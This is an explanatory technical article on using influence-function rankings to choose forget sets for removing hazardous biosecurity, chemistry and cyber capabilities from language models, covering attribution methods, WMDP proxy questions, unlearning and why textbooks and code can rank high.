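# Harmless documents that rank high for hazardous capabilities, and where to cut an influence ranking into a forget set

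## Influence scores, forget sets and hazardous capability

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behavior back to the documents it learned from. A large language model can learn from hundreds of millions of documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers and code. Given a query, which consists of a prompt and its answer, an attribution method assigns each training document an influence score. The score estimates how much the model's probability of giving that answer would change if the document had more or less weight in training, or were left out. Sorting the documents by score produces an influence ranking.

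Some of what language models learn could help a person build a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems. A developer who knew which documents such a hazardous capability came from could delete them and train again, or alter the model to remove what it learned from them. The documents chosen for removal form the forget set. A developer could choose them by ranking the training documents by influence score, but harmless documents can rank high, and the developer has to decide how far down the ranking the forget set should extend. How serious these two problems are depends on what the score measures.

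### From one deleted document to a formula

The simplest way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), defines this leave-one-out influence as the model's loss on the query after training without the document, minus its loss after training with it. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a positive difference means the document helped. Scoring n documents takes n + 1 training runs in principle. In practice it takes many more, because two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, and only an average over repeated runs separates the document's effect from chance.

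Influence functions, which statisticians devised in the 1970s, replace the retraining with calculus. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The derivation begins with what training tries to do, which is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N documents:

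J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one document z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters shift a little and become a function of ε. At the new minimum the gradient of the total loss is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives the rate at which the parameters move:

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction of parameter space. To get from parameters to behaviour, let f(θ) be the log-probability of the query's answer given its prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of the document on the query is

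I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula has three factors. The query gradient ∇f is the direction of parameter change that makes the answer more likely. The document gradient, with its minus sign, is the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. If the two agree, the score is positive. The inverse curvature matrix between them determines how much each direction counts. In a hypothetical model with two parameters, suppose the document pushes both by one unit, and a change in either makes the answer more likely by the same amount. If the loss has curvature 10 along one parameter and 0.1 along the other, they contribute 1/10 = 0.1 and 1/0.1 = 10 to the score, so the flat direction supplies 99% of the total. A direction is flat when the rest of the corpus hardly constrains it, so a document gets a high score by determining something that the other documents leave open.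 Errors in the estimated curvature also do the most harm in flat directions.

Adding one copy of a document corresponds to ε = 1/N and removing one to ε = −1/N, and the linear estimate predicts equal and opposite effects. Grosse and colleagues interpret their scores on the scale of one added copy, so a score of 1 means that the log-probability of the whole answer rises by 1, which multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.7. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 1 in 370. In the eight queries whose score distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and no training sequence scored above 1.

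The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, which is false for neural networks. Many settings fit the data equally well, developers stop training early, and H may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to H that never has negative curvature, and the damping term λI adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. With this replacement, the score predicts how the model would respond to a small change in a document's weight while staying close to its present parameters and outputs, rather than what a fresh training run would produce. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this local response, but left open how well it tracks training itself.

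### EK-FAC, TrackStar and MAGIC

For a model with billions of parameters, G has billions of rows and columns, which makes it too large to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), the method that Grosse and colleagues scaled up, treats each layer separately. It approximates the layer's curvature by the product of two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then re-estimates the curvature along each resulting direction. This has to be done only once per model. The document gradients require more computation, since computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much as the pretraining did. For most of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues scored a sample of at least ten million sequences, and they reused each document gradient for many queries.

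*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method designed to search the whole corpus. TrackStar compresses each document gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection and stores the result for reuse in every later query. The computation grows in proportion to model size and corpus size, and the paper applies the method to an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or a piece of one). TrackStar also scales every gradient to length 1, so that documents with unusually large gradients do not dominate every ranking. The score is therefore a cosine between −1 and 1, and the earlier interpretation in terms of a factor of e does not apply.

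*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of a query's loss with respect to the weight of every document, without using the curvature matrix. It fixes the random seed and the order of the data, then differentiates the loss backward through every update of the training run. This takes three to five times as much compute as training the model and must be repeated for each new query. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard recipes need adjusting to meet this condition.

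The usual test of how much accuracy the extra money buys is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain each time, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the open-source attribution library of that name, reports results for GPT-2, a small and old language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With 50 queries and 400 retrained models, MAGIC scored 0.98, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. SOURCE, an intermediate method that uses a handful of checkpoints saved during training, scored 0.39.

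So the methods that scale to a pretraining corpus predict the results of retraining least accurately, at least for a small model and harmless text. MAGIC's near-perfect figure may not hold for forget sets, because the test deletes documents at random, whereas a forget set removes the most influential ones together. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that MAGIC's accuracy falls as the share of deleted data grows from 1% to 20%.

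Attribution tools are improving fast. Quirke and colleagues could run EK-FAC on models of up to 14 billion parameters on one machine with eight A100 processors. A few months later, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported in *dattri-LLM* that they had run several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four newer processors, at an average throughput 3.2 times that of the fastest competing library. Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows, and say that filtering biosecurity knowledge is a case where the accuracy may be worth the extra computation. However, MAGIC and SOURCE need the intermediate states of the training run, which outsiders do not have for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. For those models, outsiders can attribute only their own fine-tuning.

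### From one query to a capability

A capability shows itself in many answers, so a ranking for a capability needs many queries. The capability score of a document is its influence averaged over k of them:

C(z) = (1/k) Σ I(z, q)

Summing instead of averaging gives the same ranking on a different scale. Because the influence formula is linear in the query gradient, one can average the query gradients first and score each document once. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that the same holds for MAGIC. One backward pass through training can compute scores for any weighted combination of queries, so a capability score over a thousand questions needs one pass instead of a thousand. However, averaging gives a low score to a document that is indispensable for one question in a thousand and useless for the others.

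Adding up the scores of several documents is riskier. Quirke and colleagues state that this assumes removing a group changes the model by roughly the sum of the single removals, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report that for related documents the true effect is often larger. For example, if the training data contains two copies of an article, the model can still learn the content after either copy is deleted, so each has a leave-one-out influence near zero, even though deleting both removes the content. Predictions of a forget set's effect that rely on summed scores can therefore be too low.

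### Questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge

Queries for a hazardous capability are hard to publish safely, because a public list of questions and answers about building weapons would itself help attackers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which consists of several thousand four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

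Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. They want models to keep general science and lack detailed knowledge of weapons. WMDP tests the level in between, with questions that relate to the dangerous material in one of three ways. Some cover precursors to it. For example, research on enhancing pathogens comes before the making of new ones, so a model that lacks knowledge of the former should also lack much of the latter. Others cover neighbouring topics. In chemistry, topics such as synthesis and procurement range from innocent to very sensitive, and the questions stay near the boundary without crossing it. The rest cover components, such as the parts of a cyberweapon whose main use is attack.

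A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot answer the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model that answers them well may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. Li and colleagues also checked the substitution using 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after treatment to remove the knowledge. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers only two models and one domain, and both sets of questions came from the same project.

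If the queries are about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, the ranking scores documents by their influence on the model's knowledge of those topics. Much of that material is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work as well as misuse. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, found that even on harmless topics, top-ranked examples are relevant on average but do not always contain the property in question.

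Quirke and colleagues tried MAGIC on this proxy. They took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on strictly filtered data and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the specialist texts that accompany WMDP. They then gave each token a capability score for the biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the evaluation loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The ranking therefore found text that mattered for the proxy. But most of this corpus was specialist text, so the experiment gives little evidence of where textbooks would rank in ordinary pretraining data.

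### Three uses of a forget set

A forget set is usually paired with a retain set. In privacy research, the retain set is everything left in the corpus after the deletion. In work on hazardous knowledge, it tends to be a body of text that represents what the model should keep. Collateral damage is any harmless capability the model loses along with the forget set, and residual hazard is any hazardous capability that remains.

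A developer can use a forget set to filter documents out of the data before training. The influence scores must then come from an earlier or smaller model, because computing them requires a trained one, and Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential sequences change considerably with model size. Many filtering projects instead use a classifier that judges each document by its content. Whichever filter is used, users who can fine-tune the finished model can put the hazardous knowledge back, as Li and colleagues note.

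Deletion followed by retraining starts from an existing model. The developer scores the model's training data, deletes the forget set and trains again from scratch. This use takes the most compute, and researchers judge the others against it because it carries out the counterfactual that influence scores only estimate.

Gradient-based unlearning avoids the second training run and changes the weights of the existing model by further training. The method that Li and colleagues propose minimises a sum of two terms,

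loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards those of a novice in the subject. The retain loss keeps its activations on the retain set where they were, and α sets the balance between the two losses. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from about 65% to about 30%, where guessing would give 25%.

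The last of these takes less compute than retraining, but the two can have different aims. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use "untraining" for removing the effect of the particular documents in the forget set, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that those documents exemplify. If a forget set contains two of the many documents that teach some fact, a model retrained without those two will still learn the fact from the others, which is the correct result for untraining but a failure for unlearning.

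If a harmless textbook in the forget set is deleted from the training data, the model loses what the book added to the remaining corpus, which may be very little if other books cover the same material. Gradient-based unlearning instead uses the textbook as an example of what to forget, and the damage can spread to the book's whole subject.

### An invented corpus

The table below gives invented numbers for an invented corpus of 10,455 documents. Hazard influence is a document's capability score for a hazardous capability. Control influence is the same kind of score for control tasks, which are harmless tasks used for comparison to help identify documents that are useful for everything.

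| Documents | Number | Hazard influence, each | Control influence, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy outliers | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Specialist hazardous papers | 10 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Advanced textbooks | 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Introductory science | 200 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Code | 200 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

Over the whole corpus, hazard influence adds up to 100 and control influence to 79, in arbitrary units. The largest values are well above what Grosse and colleagues saw for single queries. The noisy outliers represent documents that score high on any query because of a fault in the estimate. The table leaves out documents with negative scores, which real rankings also contain.

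## Why textbooks, introductory science and code rank high

A benign high-influence document has no hazardous content but ranks near the top for a hazardous capability. A textbook page on how cells copy DNA would be one if it helped a model answer questions about enhancing pathogens. Identifying such a document requires judging what it contains and estimating what it contributed to the model.

A document's style is a poor guide to whether it is hazardous, because a tutorial on a dangerous method can be as patient and well organised as a textbook. Attribution studies also tend to score short extracts, so a long book can appear in the ranking as hundreds of pieces, only a few of them hazardous. Some documents can't be clearly classed as harmful or harmless because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, whether data is harmful depends on context.

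Mislabelled documents are a separate problem, because a person or classifier can misjudge a document's content whether or not the document has any influence. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier over pretraining data. Of 975 documents that the classifier had predicted to be severely harmful, a second round of annotation confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets and source code. Correcting the label solves the problem for a safety data sheet, but a developer still has to decide whether to delete a high-influence document that is already correctly labelled benign.

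### How averaging favours general documents

Suppose a developer has 100 queries. A specialist paper has an influence of 1.0 on one of them and none on the other 99, so its capability score is 1.0/100 = 0.01. An introductory text has an influence of 0.05 on every query, so its capability score is 0.05 and it ranks above the paper. The paper makes the answer to its one query 2.7 times as likely, while the introductory text makes every answer about 5% more likely. In a ranking for that one query, the paper would be far ahead.

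More generally, a document with influence s on m of the k queries, and none on the others, has the capability score

C = (m/k) × s

With 100 queries, the paper overtakes the introductory text once it has an influence of 1.0 on more than five of them. The biosecurity part of WMDP has about 1,200 questions, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a web page about a data-filtering project. If the introductory text still contributed 0.05 to each, the paper would need an influence of 1.0 on more than 60. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how broad the query set is. If all the queries concerned one narrow method, a paper on that method could help with most of them and rank above the introductory text.

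Each query gradient is the sum of a part that all the queries share and a part specific to that query. Averaging over k queries keeps the shared part at full size and divides each specific part by k. A document whose gradient matches the shared part therefore keeps its whole score, while one that matches a single specific part keeps 1/k of it. The shared part can reflect scientific knowledge that every question requires, but also reading comprehension or the test's four-choice format.

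All this assumes that some documents help a little with many queries. The best evidence on whether they do comes from school mathematics.

### Facts, procedures and code

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the documents that influence factual answers with those that influence mathematical reasoning. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, drawn from every stage of pretraining, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries per model. Both models got the same reasoning questions about the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also got two-step arithmetic, and the larger one got linear equations. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by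 the answer's information content, which is the negative logarithm of its probability.

Ruis and colleagues tested whether a model answering mathematical questions is closer to looking up stored answers or applying a learned method. If it applies a method, it should depend on much the same documents whatever the numbers, rather than on different documents for each sum. They correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of queries. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual questions. One worksheet on the order of arithmetic operations reached the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, while a page of general trivia, which ranked first for a question about the tallest mountain, reached the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual queries.

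Individual documents also usually had less influence on the reasoning answers, per unit of information, than on the factual ones. Procedural documents therefore have a small influence on many queries, like the introductory text in the worked example, while documents that state a fact resemble the specialist paper.

Similar wording could also produce the correlations. Ruis and colleagues tested this with control queries that look like the real ones but need no reasoning, such as a prompt that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. For the smaller model, the scores for one such prompt had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the slope questions. The larger model's results were more mixed. Of its 190 pairs of slope questions, 138 were more highly correlated than any pairing of a slope question with another kind of query. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear equations passed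 the equivalent test, and Ruis and colleagues attributed the correlations for that task mainly to superficial causes. Layout also mattered elsewhere, and the highest correlations came from pairs that shared both the procedure and the format of the worked answer. The case for procedural knowledge is therefore good for slopes and arithmetic but weak for linear equations.

The content of the documents also supports this. Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each query in its top 500 documents, after dividing each document's score by the size of its gradient to reduce noise. For the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual queries and 7.4% of the reasoning queries, though the 7.4% represents only two answers. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Some of the missing answers were in the sample but ranked low. For example, the two documents that together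 contained a full arithmetic answer ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million.

Documents that explain the method often ranked high. For the slope questions, documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 queries with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. They included a multiple-choice exercise with its solution and a short JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line, and neither contains the numbers in the questions.

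Ruis and colleagues also compared the sources of the top-ranked documents with the make-up of the pretraining data. For reasoning queries, documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many pages on programming and mathematics, appeared in the top portions of the rankings about ten times as often as chance would predict. In the top 50, they appeared 50 times as often for the smaller model and 62 times as often for the larger. Other code appeared about twice as often as expected. For factual queries, Wikipedia and a collection of mathematics and trivia were the most over-represented sources.

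But the same sources were about as over-represented at the bottom of the reasoning rankings, among the documents that made the answers less likely. Code strongly affects these answers in both directions, so deleting all of it would remove negative influence along with positive. StackExchange and other code were also over-represented for the reasoning controls, which need no calculation, so part of code's high rank may come from something other than reasoning. arXiv preprints were less prominent for the controls than for the real questions, so they are a better candidate for helping with reasoning itself.

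Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the models may instead depend on documents so rare that the sample missed them. They argue against this explanation on the grounds that the top-ranked documents are plainly relevant, the correlations are strong, and the controls do not reproduce those correlations. They also think it very unlikely that a model would learn to subtract and multiply small numbers from rare documents.

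That last argument is convincing for arithmetic but not for hazardous capability, where the specialist documents may well be rare. In the invented corpus of the previous section, a random 1% sample would contain about four of the 440 textbooks, introductory texts and code files, but would have only about a one in ten chance of containing any of the ten specialist papers. A ranking based on a sample can therefore look more benign than a ranking of the whole corpus.

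Ruis and colleagues also confirm that the most influential documents change with model size, even when the same kinds of documents rank high. When Cohere's two models answered the same prompt, their document scores had an average correlation of 0.02.

### Science questions averaged over a whole test

Ruis and colleagues ranked documents for one query at a time. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, averaged influence over whole tests, as a capability score does. They used TrackStar to score 5.68 million documents from the pretraining data of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for their influence on four multiple-choice tests. Two of the tests, ARC-Challenge (1,172 reasoning questions) and the STEM part of MMLU (3,018 knowledge questions), cover science. They then sorted the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats and calculated the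 average influence of each combination.

Documentation, such as technical manuals, was the most helpful format for both science tests and a test of social-science knowledge, and the second most helpful for a test of everyday social reasoning. Academic writing was in the top three for every test except social reasoning, and news articles were in the bottom three for all four. This fits the idea that reference material helps with a wide range of questions.

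Scientific content can hardly explain why legal notices came second for STEM knowledge, ahead of academic writing. Matlin and colleagues also took roughly equal numbers of documents from each combination of topic and format, so their averages describe a typical document of each kind but do not show which kinds are most common at the top of a ranking. They did not sort the dedicated collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, the sources that stood out in the Cohere models.

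Matlin and colleagues checked their scores by making the model unlearn high-scoring documents on a topic and comparing the damage with the effect of unlearning random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the high-scoring documents did clearly more damage to social reasoning, but the difference was weak for STEM knowledge and absent for the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. There is therefore only thin evidence that documents scoring high for scientific ability contribute to it.

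### From school mathematics to hazardous capability

To get from these results to a prediction about hazardous capability takes several premises, and some are better supported than others.

*Hazardous capability combines recall with procedure.* This is well supported, at least for the tests used as proxies for it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), from EleutherAI's filtering project, describes the WMDP biosecurity questions as testing factual knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses to evaluate a language model, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

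*Much of the required knowledge is general.* *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, includes 3,773 knowledge questions in chemistry and biology, of which 3,469 (92%) fall into two classes of general enabling science. The classes closest to misuse appear mainly in a separate set of 200 harmful requests and in scenarios for testing defences. WMDP has a similar mixture. *Token Buncher* (2025) points out that a significant portion of it is benign specialised knowledge. One WMDP question is about a method for screening synthetic DNA orders, which is a defensive task. These figures describe test questions, and a real attack could require a quite different balance of general and specialist knowledge. Even so, general documents will rank higher when the query set is full of general science.

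A model's recall of a fact depends on documents that state it, while its ability to carry out a procedure depends on general documents that demonstrate the method. The results from Cohere's models support this for trivia and school mathematics. Extending it to laboratory work is the weakest part of the argument. A slope formula applies to any pair of points, but a laboratory protocol may be a fixed list of steps that the model has to remember. In that case, specialist protocols would rank high and textbooks would not. Working out a dilution is more like the mathematics, and cybersecurity may be even closer, because an attacker applies general programming skills to unfamiliar software. Ruis and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether their results hold for other types of reasoning.

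General documents can reach the top only if each one keeps enough influence individually. This is doubtful for introductory science, because thousands of texts cover the same material and the thousandth explanation of DNA replication adds very little. Averaging over many queries favours these texts, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether that outweighs the effect of repetition. The arithmetic worksheet is some evidence that repetition doesn't always keep a document from ranking high, since arithmetic is also common in pretraining data and the worksheet repeatedly reached the top ten.

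If all of this holds, a ranking for a hazardous capability should mix specialist papers with textbooks, introductory science and code. Some high ranks will be errors of the method, but probably not all, since Ruis and colleagues found that removing top-ranked fine-tuning examples lowers accuracy more than removing random ones.

No published study appears to have ranked pretraining documents for hazardous queries, so the claim rests on analogy. Quirke and colleagues came close. They ran a biosecurity experiment on fine-tuning data, and their paper also includes a configuration file for ranking a general pretraining mix against the average of the WMDP biosecurity questions, but they give no results for that ranking.

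A direct test looks feasible. EleutherAI describes a collection, released with WMDP, of about 20,000 papers labelled as biorisk proxy knowledge and about 60,000 general biology papers. Researchers could add both groups to a model's pretraining data, score each paper's influence on the model's answers to the WMDP questions, and count how many general papers rank among the specialist ones. This would answer the question for biology research papers, but not for school-level science or code.

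## Method error or real prerequisite

A harmless document can rank high because its score is wrong, or because the model learned something from it that the hazardous task needs. Deleting a document with a wrong score doesn't change the hazardous capability, but deleting a real prerequisite may weaken it, along with any legitimate work that draws on the same knowledge.

Some documents fit neither description well. A document can have a large, correctly estimated effect on the hazardous answers because it changes the model's answers to everything. Its score is accurate but gives a developer no information specific to the hazard.

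### Global and local influence

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, noticed that influence functions kept returning the same few training examples for very different test inputs, and that many of these examples were outliers or mislabelled. The model predicts such an example badly, so training on it moves the parameters a long way, which affects many predictions. The paper calls this global influence and contrasts it with local influence, the effect on one prediction.

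RelatIF, short for relative influence, ranks examples by how much they affect the query for a fixed amount of change to the model. Giving a document z an extra weight ε changes the log-probability of the query's answer by ε I(z) and moves the parameters by −ε H⁻¹∇L(z). Suppose the parameters may move by a distance of at most δ:

|ε| × ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖ ≤ δ

The effect on the query grows in proportion to ε, so it is largest at the limit, where |ε| = δ / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. There it has the size

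δ × |I(z)| / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖

Since δ is the same for every document, dropping it doesn't change the ranking. The relative score is then the influence score divided by the distance the document moves the parameters.

A second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead. For a model trained on log-probabilities, one can replace H with the Fisher matrix F, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the loss gradient for an answer drawn from the model itself. The document's average squared effect on such answers, per unit of weight, is then

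E[(gᵀF⁻¹∇L(z))²] = ∇L(z)ᵀ F⁻¹ F F⁻¹ ∇L(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last expression is the document's self-influence S(z), the value the influence formula gives when the document is its own query. Limiting ε² S(z) to δ² gives the score I(z)/√S(z), which is the document's effect on the query divided by its typical effect on the model's predictions. Chang and colleagues note that scaling gradients to length 1 in TrackStar is equivalent to using this score.

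Barshan and colleagues tested both versions of RelatIF on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They found the most influential training image for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary influence functions picked only 2,704 different images, and the classifier gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. The second version picked 8,776 different images, with an average probability of 0.94.

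They then deleted each method's top-ranked training image for each of 100 test images and retrained. Deleting the ordinary method's choice raised the loss on the test image by 0.0106 on average, and deleting RelatIF's choice raised it by 0.0086, a difference within the margin of error. But deleting the ordinary method's choices changed the losses across the training set about 13 times as much as deleting RelatIF's did. The outliers therefore did influence the test images, but they also influenced nearly everything else.

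### Large gradients and wrong scores

That classifier is simple enough for influence functions to work well. In larger models, a big gradient can also make the score wrong. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) used influence functions to find the training text behind leaked personal information. Samples containing a few tokens with very large gradients often ranked high, but when Liu and Yang retrained without those samples, the parameters changed little, and sometimes not at all. In a separate test on digit images, the estimation error grew in proportion to gradient size.

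Chang and colleagues found the same problem in a web corpus of 365 million passages. They took the ten top-ranked passages for each of about 5,400 factual queries, trained the finished model for one more step on each passage, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The average gain was 0.04% without scaling to length 1 and 1.95% with it.

This is surprising, because scaling demotes passages with a large overall effect, and those should have moved the answer most. Chang and colleagues conclude that scaling removes noise. The unscaled rankings often contained long, irrelevant texts. Even TrackStar's full method ranked a podcast announcement first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. Chang and colleagues suspect the cause is summing gradients over a whole passage, which lets a barely relevant phrase build up a high score through repetition. One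 extra training step differs from deletion and retraining, but the gap is too large to ignore.

The curvature matrix is another source of error. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that EK-FAC usually draws only one answer per input when it estimates the curvature, and proposes ASTRA, a method that corrects the resulting errors. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that influence scores may tolerate some errors in the curvature and be very sensitive to others.

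Leaving out the curvature makes the ranking worse. When Grosse and colleagues ranked text by plain gradient similarity, the top sequences had no noticeable relationship to the query. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested, and attributed this partly to the curvature approximation. So a developer should not assume that an odd-looking document at the top of the ranking has a subtle connection to the hazard.

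### The low-loss penalty

Well-learned text has the opposite problem. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, show that gradient-based methods give low scores to examples the model already predicts confidently. They call this the low-loss penalty. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is a product:

∇L(z) = (change in loss per change in the model's output) × (change in output per change in parameters)

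The first factor shrinks as the prediction improves. If a language model gives the correct next token probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw output for that token is p − 1. The derivative is −0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and −0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Other things being equal, the less likely token contributes 99 times as much to the document's gradient.

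Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the effect by adding 150 images of a handwritten zero, labelled as airplanes, to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them always answered "airplane". The 150 images were clearly responsible, but none of the standard methods consistently ranked them in the top five, and influence functions ranked frogs first. The methods missed the zeros because the networks had learned them so well that the gradients for those images were tiny.

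Renormalised influence removes the penalty by replacing each document gradient with a vector of length 1 in the same direction:

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L(z, θ) / ‖∇L(z, θ)‖)

With this change, the top five were consistently zeros. The calculation takes less compute than RelatIF's because it needs only the size of the document gradient, before any curvature correction.

The penalty can distort both the top and the bottom of a ranking for a hazardous capability. Garbled text stays unpredictable however long training lasts, so it keeps a large gradient and can rank high. A specialist paper that appears in several copies may become easy to predict, which shrinks its gradient and places it below harmless text. When a ranking is full of benign documents, hazardous ones may therefore be too low in it to be noticed.

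Normalising also has a drawback, because the high-loss text it discounts can be what taught the model something. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) planted rules in the training data of a spam filter, such as that every message in French is spam. For messages covered by a rule, they measured the share of each method's returned examples that the same rule covered. The share was 76% to 82% for ordinary influence functions and 20% to 30% for RelatIF. The planted examples were hard to classify and had high losses, so RelatIF discarded them. Rare technical text may be hard to predict for similar reasons.

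### Influence packed into a few tokens

Grosse and colleagues use a rule of thumb to catch suspicious sequences. They split a sequence's influence into contributions a₁, a₂, … from its tokens and calculate

‖a‖₂ / ‖a‖₁ = √(Σ aₜ²) / Σ |aₜ|

The ratio is 1 if a single token carries all the influence, and 1/√k if k tokens share it equally. They mark a sequence as spurious if the ratio exceeds 2/3, so two equal tokens (0.71) exceed the threshold but three (0.58) do not. If one token stands out in a sequence of 512 and the rest contribute evenly, that token needs about two-thirds of the total influence to exceed the threshold.

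Grosse and colleagues adopted the rule because such sequences often looked irrelevant to the query, but they left open whether the sparse scores are errors or genuine influence. Liu and Yang found that a few tokens with huge gradients were behind false leads, which suggests error. But the scores could also be genuine, because one word can contain everything a document teaches about a fact, and a token's gradient also depends on the text around it. If the network gathers a sentence's meaning at a punctuation mark, the influence may appear on a full stop.

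The rule also misses some junk. A page that repeats an irrelevant phrase 100 times spreads its influence over at least 100 tokens, so its ratio is at most about 0.1 if they contribute equally. A "spurious" mark is best treated as a reason to inspect the document.

### Tests for telling the two apart

The easiest test is to normalise the scores and rank the documents again. If a document falls sharply, it has a large gradient or a broad effect on the model, but we cannot tell from the fall whether the effect is real, as the digit images and the planted spam rules both show. Documents that stay near the top are less likely to rank high because of gradient size alone.

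Control queries, like those Ruis and colleagues used for mathematics, can show whether a document's rank depends on how the questions look. More recent evidence suggests that appearance can matter a great deal. Kim, Jung and colleagues rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compared the gradients (*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, 2026). Different benchmarks in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, but the same benchmark in two different classes of format, such as lettered options and true-or-false, had a similarity near zero.

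A document could therefore rank high for WMDP because it contains multiple-choice exercises. Such a document may well improve the WMDP score, but by teaching test-taking skill, which an attacker does not need. To check for this, a developer could rewrite the hazardous questions as free-text questions, or write harmless questions with four options, and see which change affects the document's rank. Kim and colleagues measured plain gradient similarity between fine-tuning examples, so the effect may be weaker for pretraining documents scored with a curvature correction.

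Repeating the analysis with another random seed exposes chance effects. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that randomness in the starting parameters and batch composition often obscures the influence of a single example. They recommend trusting only scores that stay stable across such variation, which they found to be rare. Even MAGIC's exact derivatives depend on the order of documents in the training run. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia edits affect language models, scored documents over several seeds because pilot work had shown noise that the method's own validation missed.

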